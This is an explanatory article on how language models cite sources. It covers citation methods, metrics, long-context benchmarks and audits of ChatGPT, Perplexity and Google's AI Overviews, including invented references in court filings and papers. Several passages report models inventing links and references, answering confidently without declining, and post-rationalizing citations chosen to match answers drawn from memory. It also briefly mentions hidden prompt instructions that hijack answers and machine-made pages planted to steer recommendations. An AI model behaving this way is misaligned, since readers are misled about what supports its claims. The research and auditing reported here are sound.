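A web page can change after the model reads it, so an accurate quotation may fail a later check unless the software saved a copy of the page. In the search agent that Xia and colleagues tested, a smaller model read each page and passed the relevant parts to the searching model. The searching model's quotations may therefore not match the page's wording even if the page has not changed.

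Knowledge in a model's weights isn't linked to its sources, so a model that cannot search has to compose references from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the share of responses with an invented reference ranged from 10.2 to 98.4 percent, depending on the model. Among the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3 percent.

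### Markers and quotations that the model writes

The simplest way to get citations is to ask for them in the prompt:

1. Number. The software splits the documents into passages and puts a number in front of each.
2. Instruct. The prompt tells the model to end every sentence with the number of the passage that supports it.
3. Write. The model produces the number in the same way as any other token.
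4. Link. The software turns each number into a link.

The method is weakest at the third step. A model can omit the number or give the number of an unrelated passage, and a link to the wrong passage still works. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on biomedical questions, with an average of five documents per question. The models gave 81.8 percent of their citations to the first two documents, compared with 40 percent if the citations had been spread evenly.

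A model can also copy out the relevant passages or list their line numbers before it answers. The answer can then draw on text a few tokens back instead of hundreds of thousands. Banerjee and colleagues used this order. For one question, the model had to identify which character cannot eat brandade, a dish made with salt cod. It had to return line 1,284, where Stuart mentions being vegan, and then the name.

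On their version of NoLiMa, with texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models gained 9 to 19 percentage points when the prompt asked for line numbers rather than only the answer. GPT-OSS-120B gained nothing. The line-number prompt also told the models more firmly to rely on the text alone, so some of the gain may come from that instruction.

*CAGE* (2026) describes a system that maps evidence to claims before writing. The mapping step lost supporting evidence in 15.42 percent of cases, and evidence missed at this stage is hard to recover later.

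### Positions that the software fills in

Anthropic's Citations feature, which Willison (2025), in *Anthropic’s new Citations API*, described at its release in January 2025, takes the copying away from the model. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, it works like this:

1. Split. The software cuts each document into sentences, or uses pieces that the developer has prepared.
2. Answer. The model writes its answer and marks its claims with short codes that stand for a sentence or a run of sentences.
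3. Look up. The software replaces each code with the exact text and its location, which is a range of characters in a plain text file or of pages in a PDF.

In Anthropic's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The software returns the claim about the sky with the second sentence and its position, characters 20 to 36. Because the software copies the sentence, the model cannot misquote it. In Anthropic (2025), a customer that makes financial software reports that invented sources and formatting errors fell from 10 percent to zero.

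The model still chooses which sentence to cite, so a citation can quote its source exactly and be irrelevant to the claim. The feature also cannot cite charts or scanned pages that contain no extractable text. It doesn't guarantee that a claim will have a citation, and a prompt that asks only for structured data may produce few citations or none.

With an open model, software can instead block every token that would depart from the source while the model writes a quotation. Yeginbergen and colleagues compared this with three other methods, all using Gemma 3 12B. The table shows how closely the cited text matched the passage marked as evidence, on a scale of 0 to 100.

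| Method | ASQA (general) | BioASQ (biomedical) | ExpertQA (32 fields) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model copies the quotation unaided | 12.4 | 28.8 | 16.0 |
| Software blocks any departure from the source | 30.0 | 20.8 | 27.3 |
| Software swaps the quotation for the closest real passage | 41.8 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Software finds a match for each finished sentence | 75.1 | 16.8 | 32.7 |

No method was best on all three sets. The 75.1 is less impressive than it looks, because ASQA questions came with only 1.6 documents each on average, which left little text to search. On the biomedical questions, the unaided model did better than every kind of software.

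### Matching or removing passages after the answer is finished

The last row of the table describes a second pass. The model answers without citing anything, and a search then finds the source sentence closest to each sentence of the answer. The closest sentence may not support the claim. For example, if the answer gives a notice period of sixty days, the closest sentence may be from a clause that sets it at ninety.

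A second model could do the matching by meaning, but models can be poor at this too. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could spot legal citations that pointed to the wrong page. In about two thirds of the wrong citations they approved, the models said that the page "expressly states" the point or something similar. Some of the hard cases included a word-for-word quotation from the cited authority. Of those that GPT-5 wrongly approved, 92 percent quoted words that were not on the cited page, an error that a string search would have caught.

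Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, look for the passages that changed the answer instead of those that resemble it:

1. Fix the answer and split the prompt into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of sentences, about half on average, and record the probability p that the model now gives to the same answer. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
3. Fit the formula log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where v is 1 for a sentence that stayed in and 0 for one that did not. The fitting method pushes most of the weights w to zero.
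4. Return the sentences with the largest weights.

In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the method needed only 32 runs to identify the two sentences, out of 98, that were mainly responsible for the answer. It can also explain mistakes. If a model misreads a clause and states the wrong notice period, no passage supports the claim, but removing the clause changes the answer. When the researchers hid an instruction in the prompt to hijack the answer, the method ranked it first more than 95 percent of the time.

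This method is too expensive to be practical for very long prompts. With a million-token prompt, 32 runs would process about 16 million tokens, and prompt caching would save little because each run removes different sentences, starting near the top of the prompt. At Claude Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million tokens, explaining one answer would cost $128. The formula also assumes that the effects of sentences add up. This fails when a collection repeats a fact, since removing one copy changes little while another remains.

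### Citation precision and recall

Hannah Rashkin and colleagues set out the basic test of a citation in their 2023 standard, attribution to identified sources. A statement passes if a reader would agree that, according to the source, it is true. An answer can mix supported and unsupported statements, as *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) points out, so evaluators usually apply the test to each claim separately.

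Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang measured citation recall and citation precision in a 2023 study of AI search engines. Recall is the share of claims needing support that are fully supported by their citations. Precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

Suppose an answer about a lease makes eight claims that need support and includes nine citations. The cited passages fully support six of the claims, and seven of the citations support the claims they are attached to.

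- Recall = 6 / 8 = 0.75
- Precision = 7 / 9 ≈ 0.78
- F1 = 2 × 0.78 × 0.75 / (0.78 + 0.75) ≈ 0.76

A claim with no citation lowers recall and leaves precision unchanged. An irrelevant extra citation does the opposite.

Scoring rules vary between studies. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives half a point for partial support. Under this rule, if the two remaining claims in the example had partial support, recall would rise to 0.88 and F1 to 0.82. A model could score perfectly by citing the entire lease for every claim, so *LongCite* also reports the average length of the cited passages.

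Many benchmarks count a citation as right only if it appears on a fixed list. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) shows why this can be unfair. In 16 of 30 test questions whose answer appeared more than once in a document, one copy was in a different form, usually a sentence restating a chart. A model that cited the sentence could lose points because the list named only the chart.

In their study of medical guidelines, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that an accurate quotation can fall well short of fully supporting a claim. Fourteen models answered 222 questions and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A program checked the wording, and a language model judged whether the quotation supported every part of the claim. The judge agreed with two human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other. For claims with only partial support, the judge then searched the guideline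 sections in the prompt for the missing evidence. The table gives percentages of each model's claims.

| Model | Has an accurate quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Full support in the quotation or elsewhere in the sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
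| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Claude Opus 5, for example, wrote that a patient should hear about low-dose aspirin, started from 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. Its quotation covered the drug, the dose and the purpose but not the 12 weeks. Longer claims were harder to support in full. The Claude models wrote more of them, but also scored below GPT-5.4 on claims of similar length. The last column suggests that most of these claims were based on the guidelines and that the models quoted too little. Telling the models to support every point in a sentence helped most of them, though a gap remained.

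### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model also relied on that source to make the claim. For example, a model might state that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cite a document that confirms it. The reader would see the same citation whether the model took the fact from the document or recalled it from its weights and then chose a document that agreed. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization.

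Researchers tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to give cited answers. The model first answered questions using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a short phrase for which it had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added the phrase to a passage it had not cited for that statement, and asked again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time if that passage came from a random document, 57 percent if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent if the first answer had cited it for something else.

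Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a model with seven billion weights and compared each run with one that lacked the planted words. They found that a passage the answer already cites for another sentence will often stay in the answer whatever text is added to it. Counting every citation of such passages gave rates of 79 to 90 percent with the planted words, but 100 percent without them. The 55 percent from the original experiment may therefore be partly an artifact.

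Khan and Bhuyan added words to relevant passages that the model had not cited. The model then cited those passages in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of runs on three sets of questions about Wikipedia text, and in 2.9 percent on a set from the web. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model moved its citation there from the article on Ledger, which was still in the prompt. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards only for correct answers, did no better. These rates are far below 57 percent, but the model and the rule for choosing words were different, and Khan and Bhuyan counted all runs, including those in which the model did not repeat the added phrase.

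Both experiments show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. They do not show where the answer came from, because a model could take the fact from the right passage and still write the wrong citation number. Testing that requires removing the source, as ContextCite does, or examining the model's internals. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examines the internals by changing individual attention heads and other components to find those that cause a citation to appear.

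For a user who only wants to check a notice period, a correct citation is enough. Faithfulness matters more when a document contradicts what the model learned in training. *L-CiteEval* (2024) reports that open models tended to answer from their own knowledge instead of the text in the prompt. Banerjee and colleagues tested newer models by adding a line that contradicted general knowledge, and a model could answer correctly only by accepting that line. GLM-5.2 gave the right answer and cited the right lines 70 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent when the added line was true. Scores for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the Claude Sonnet models fell much more.

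### Citations over long prompts

*LongCite* was an early attempt to measure and improve citations in long prompts. Its benchmark has 1,000 questions in English and Chinese, and the models had to cite numbered sentences as they wrote. GPT-4o had a citation F1 of 65.6 out of 100, and Llama 3.1 8B had 19.7. Citing lowered GPT-4o's score for answer quality from 78.2 to 69.4.

To train a better model, the researchers had an existing model write answers, then added citations in a second pass. A search found matching chunks of 128 tokens, and the model narrowed each citation to particular sentences. After training on 44,600 of these examples, the Llama model scored 72.0 and could cite in a single pass. Its citations averaged 85 tokens, compared with 220 for GPT-4o, so a reader had less text to check.

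Asking a model to cite single sentences may make its citations worse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, reran the English questions with four open models and numbered the text in pieces of 1 to 32 sentences. Among claims that cited similar amounts of text, pieces of four to eight sentences gave the best F1 in 12 of 16 comparisons, and single sentences never did. When Llama 3.3 70B cited 8 to 15 sentences for a claim, its F1 was 0.37 with single sentences and 0.67 with eight-sentence pieces.

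Wang and colleagues suggest that a single sentence often depends on its neighbours, for example when it uses "he" for someone named earlier. Part of the gain from citing longer pieces probably comes from the scoring, because a piece counts as relevant if any of it bears on the claim. Longer pieces also give the reader more to read for each citation.

Banerjee and colleagues published the newest of these tests in October 2026, with texts of up to a million characters (about 250,000 tokens, a quarter of the usual window). In one version, the answer depends on two lines. The first gives a fact about a character, and the second gives the general fact needed to connect it with the question. The table shows how often each model cited each line.

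| Model | Line about the character | Line with the connecting fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 29.4% |

The low scores in the last column are ambiguous. The connecting fact was also general knowledge, so a model that already knew it could answer without the second line. A citation that left out that line would then be incomplete by the benchmark's rules but faithful to how the model reached its answer.

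Documents with images are harder for some models. *MMLongCite* (2025) reports citation F1 scores on one set of long illustrated documents of 87.1 for Gemini 3 Pro and 56.9 for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and none fills a million-token window.

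## How often citations hold up, and the case for requiring them

In most of the citation tests described so far, researchers supplied the documents. Products such as ChatGPT and Google Search search the web for sources, and the pages they cite can be irrelevant, unreliable or missing. Auditors measure how often that happens by collecting a product's answers and opening the links.

### Answer engines in 2023

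Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that wrote cited answers. The questions came from sources including past Google searches, a Reddit forum and an Oxford entrance exam. Paid annotators read the answers and the cited pages, and rated how useful each answer seemed on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Engine | Sentences that citations fully support | Citations that support their sentence | Perceived usefulness |
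|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

The first column is citation recall and the second is citation precision. Without YouChat, which rarely cited anything, the average recall would be 65 percent.

Bing Chat had the most precise citations but seemed the least useful, while the engine with the least precise citations seemed the most useful. Four engines are too few to establish a general rule, but Liu and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Bing Chat copied its sources closely, which kept its citations accurate even when the sources didn't answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution.

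### News answers in 2025

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could identify a news article from an excerpt, and published the results in the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025 as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose only excerpts that returned the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

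The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong 37 percent of the time and xAI's Grok 3 94 percent. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 linked to error pages.

Few people use a chatbot this way, and the researchers ran each query only once. Some publishers also block the programs AI companies use to collect pages, so a tool could not always have found the article. Blocking excuses a missing answer, but the tool still should not have invented a link.

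The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger study with the BBC on more ordinary questions, such as why the US bombed Yemen. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers collected in May and June 2025 from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

The journalists found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, followed by problems with accuracy at 20 percent and missing context at 14 percent. Sourcing problems included claims that the cited page did not support, sources that nobody could verify and missing sources. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, ChatGPT in 24 percent, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15 percent each.

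The test may have made sourcing harder than usual, because each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The EBU also has an interest in the result, since it campaigns for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work. But it also reported that the products were improving. BBC journalists found significant problems in 37 percent of answers, down from 51 percent in an earlier BBC round.

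### Google's AI Overviews in 2026

An AI Overview is the summary that Google places above its ordinary search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages.

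| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won the Oscar for original screenplay, as a cited page confirms |
| Supported in looser terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars end around 10:30 p.m., a time that one source gave for 2025 |
| Cited pages conflict | 1.4% | A film came out in 2024, though another cited page gives 2023 |
| Cited pages contradict the claim | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, though the source describes a flyby |
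| Cited pages do not mention it | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella, though no cited page mentions AXS |

Xu and colleagues counted the last three rows, 11.0 percent of claims, as unsupported. That figure could be too high, because they did not read cited pages on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and similar sites, which may have supported some of the claims. It could also be too low, because they accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the link was beside the wrong sentence.

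The newest audit found far worse results for health questions. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, each with a list of points that doctors want a good answer to include or avoid. Google produced an overview for 96.4 percent of the questions.

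The researchers ran a classifier, a model trained to label text as supported or unsupported, on 12,175 statements with citations they could check. It labelled 47.1 percent as supported. On a sample of 100 statements, the classifier was stricter than human readers. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 56.7 percent were supported, give or take about 11 to 12 percentage points. In one unsupported statement, the overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages advised.

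A further 20.8 percent of all statements were factual claims with no citation. If those count as failures, citations supported about 40 percent of the factual statements the researchers could assess. Overviews with no sources were more common for high-risk questions (17.6 percent) than for low-risk ones (6.4 percent).

One audit found 11 percent of claims unsupported and the other about 43 percent of cited statements. Neither figure is a general error rate for AI Overviews, and the gap between them has several likely causes. Half of the trending searches were about sport, where a typical claim is a score or a date. The health questions averaged 44 words and often needed advice with conditions attached. Xu and colleagues also tested about 13 short claims per overview, while Agnoli and colleagues tested about seven longer statements per overview, and longer statements contain more details that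 a source might not support.

### References that do not exist

Some citations name works that don't exist. In 2023 a federal judge in New York penalized two lawyers whose brief relied on precedents invented by ChatGPT. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since collected court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. His count was 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

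The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists 462 from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth. The latest counts may still rise as he finds more decisions. He credits better models and tools for the decline, and does not consider the problem major. He says the database also includes other kinds of invented content, such as false arguments, and does not try to cover every fake citation that reaches a court.

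Legal research tools that search a database before answering also make mistakes. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found error rates of 17 to 33 percent in such tools.

Invented references in scientific papers are still increasing. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers published from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and about half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

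Estimates of the number of invented references vary widely. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) puts it at about 147,000 for 2025 alone, across four large collections of papers. For PubMed Central, it estimates that 0.27 percent of references are invented. Topaz and colleagues used the same collection and found about 0.004 percent among the references they checked. Their study also covers earlier years, when fewer references were invented, which explains part of the gap. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the two studies, adds another likely reason. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a catalogue number, which an invented reference may lack.

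Automatic detection can also produce many false alarms. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), researchers flagged 464 suspicious references in papers on computing education, then checked them by hand and found that only 30 were invented. Invented references also tend to be concentrated in a few papers. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reports 13 invented references in 50 surveys of AI research, all in four of the surveys.

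When a paper includes an invented reference, bibliographic databases may list that reference as a real work, and other researchers and AI systems can then copy it from the databases. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates that 78.8 percent of the invented references in papers submitted to arXiv, a server for research papers, get past its moderators.

### The argument for citable sources

The idea that a language model should cite its sources is older than ChatGPT. In 2021 Donald Metzler and three colleagues at Google proposed replacing the search index with a single model that would answer questions in prose, as a human expert would, and cite its sources. Chirag Shah and Emily Bender objected in 2022 that people need to see and compare a range of sources, which a single generated answer hides. CJR quotes them as saying that language models used for search "take away transparency and user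 agency". Both sides thought sources mattered, but they disagreed about whether citations under a finished answer are enough.

One argument for requiring citations is that a reader cannot inspect a model's weights to find out where a claim came from. Without a citation, the reader has to trust the answer or research the question again.

With a citation, the reader only has to judge whether the cited page supports the sentence. This doesn't require expertise in the subject or knowledge of how the model works. Citations also make outside audits possible. Liu and colleagues left ChatGPT and Google's Bard out of their 2023 study because neither gave citations.

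The citation must also save time. Suppose that opening a cited page takes c minutes, a fresh search takes s minutes and a share p of citations hold up. A reader who tries the citation first, and searches again only if it fails, spends on average

c + (1 − p) × s

minutes. This is less than s whenever c is less than p × s. If checking takes one minute and 56.7 percent of citations hold up, as in the health audit, the citation saves time when a fresh search would take more than about 1.8 minutes. If 90 percent hold up, the break-even point is 1.1 minutes. Liu and colleagues' annotators took about four minutes to rate a whole answer and check every citation in it, so checking one claim should usually be quick.

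Citations also help people find where an error began. In the EBU's study, a Radio France journalist asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini treated a satirical radio segment as news and attributed to Wikipedia a claim about Musk's appeal to extremists. By following the sources, the reviewers found that Gemini's link led to an unrelated video from The Telegraph, and that the Wikipedia page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled Le Monde article. Each of these faults needs a different correction, and an answer without sources would have hidden all of them.

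Sphere, the tax-compliance company that kept retrieval in its product, relies on such checks. According to TWIML AI's podcast notes, tax experts review the system's conclusions, and their feedback goes into the system. The notes include a claim that the system makes experts nearly 100 times as fast, but no explanation of how this was measured.

### Whether readers check, and whom they trust

Readers rarely open the links. *User First Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center found in 2025 that people clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1 percent of visits to pages that showed one. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent and did not make users more satisfied.

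Citations can still be useful when few people follow them, mainly because software can check them before anyone sees the answer. When Xu and colleagues compared 100 of their program's verdicts with human judgments, 98 matched. A company could run a similar program on each draft and remove or mark the claims that fail. A reader who finds an error can also report it, though this helps others only if the company acts on the report. And people who answer for their work, such as lawyers, have more reason to follow a citation than someone looking up a film's release date.

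Unchecked citations may make false statements more believable. Agnoli and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Yifan Ding and colleagues in which people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. But in Agnoli and colleagues' own audit, overviews with better-supported statements scored no higher on the doctors' criteria, and overviews without citations earned 40.4 percent of the points for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2 percent for those with citations.

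One possible reason is that the model writes from its weights and then looks for pages that agree, as in the post-rationalization that Wallat and colleagues describe. Agnoli and colleagues could not test this explanation. Missing content also accounted for 89 percent of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and readers cannot tell from a citation what the answer leaves out.

This objection is persuasive against products that display citations without checking them, but it doesn't show that answers would be better without citations. Without them, some readers would trust the answers less, but those who wanted to check would have no place to start. Liu and colleagues also distinguish a verifiable statement, which a reader can trace to a source, from a true one, since a page can fully support a claim and still be wrong.

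### Poor and planted sources

A search system can cite a source accurately and still mislead the reader if the source is bad. In a September 2026 audit by NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, 48.2 percent of 168 chatbot answers about elections cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard would benefit if AI companies bought its labels, but others can check the sites' political ties.

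Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, sent 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A detector classed about 16 percent of the cited sources as AI-generated. This is a rough measure of how much the tools rely on machine-written text, since such detectors make mistakes. It doesn't measure how much of that text is false, because a page written with AI can be accurate.

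Some people publish pages to influence AI answers. *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026), a post on the blog The AI Downside, describes an audit by Trellner Research of three linked websites with 215,128 machine-made pages recommending software. These sites had become the third-largest source behind Perplexity's product recommendations. The blog exists to document the harms of AI, so its summary deserves some caution.

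The evidence on ordinary searches is more favourable. Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 using ratings by experts and the public. The sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the other results on the same page, but they could score only 60 percent of the cited links and 49 percent of the others. Agnoli and colleagues found the reverse for health questions, where the overviews relied more on commercial health publishers and less on government services and academic hospitals. The differences on their credibility measures were small.

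Requiring citations does not stop people from planting sources, and it may encourage them, since a cited page gains visibility. But citations also expose the practice. NewsGuard could count the partisan sites because the chatbots cited them. If a model had absorbed the same articles in training and repeated them from its weights, an auditor reading its answers could not have seen where they came from. This exposure only partly protects readers, because someone who sees the name of an unfamiliar local paper has no reason to suspect it.

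### One answer from many sources

Shah and Bender's objection would apply even if every citation were accurate. A page of search results puts competing accounts next to each other, while a generated answer usually gives one. In the film example, one cited page gave 2023 as the release year and another gave 2024, but the overview mentioned only 2024.

Cited pages disagreed about 1.4 percent of the claims in that audit (1,367). Hidden disagreement is probably more common than that, because Xu and colleagues could detect a conflict only if Google had cited both sides. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns that the citations a system displays are not a full record of what it retrieved. The system may have read and dropped a page that disagreed.

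However, AI Overviews draw on a wider range of websites than the first page of results. The five most common sites accounted for 20 percent of the overviews' citations but 47 percent of the links on the first page. Nearly 30 percent of the cited sites did not appear on that page. A reader who opened all the citations might see more variety than one who opened the top results, but the click rates suggest that hardly anyone does.

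A model could reduce the problem by reporting the disagreement and citing each side. The program that found the 1,367 conflicts could also flag them before an answer appears, but that would not help if the search step had retrieved only one side. A reader who wants to know the positions on a contested question is still better served by a list of results, or by an answer that presents several sources separately.

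### Whether a longer window helps

A longer context window lets a model read whole pages instead of short extracts, so the model can quote more of the evidence. The longer window also leaves room for sources that disagree.

But the size of the context window probably doesn't limit how well citations hold up in these products. Google's overviews cited about eight pages on average. Even at 5,000 tokens per page, those pages would take up roughly 40,000 tokens, or 4 percent of a million-token window, yet the overviews still made claims that none of them supported. Outsiders can't tell how much of each page Google gives its model, so longer extracts might help somewhat.

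A model with a thousand pages in its prompt may answer without citing any of them unless the user or the software asks for sources. Even then, someone has to check the citations, because an accurate quotation may support only part of a claim, as often happened in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' tests on medical guidelines.

Citations become more valuable as the prompt gets longer. Checking a cited passage takes about as long in a thousand-page collection as in a ten-page one. Without a citation, a reader has to search the whole collection, which takes longer with every document added.
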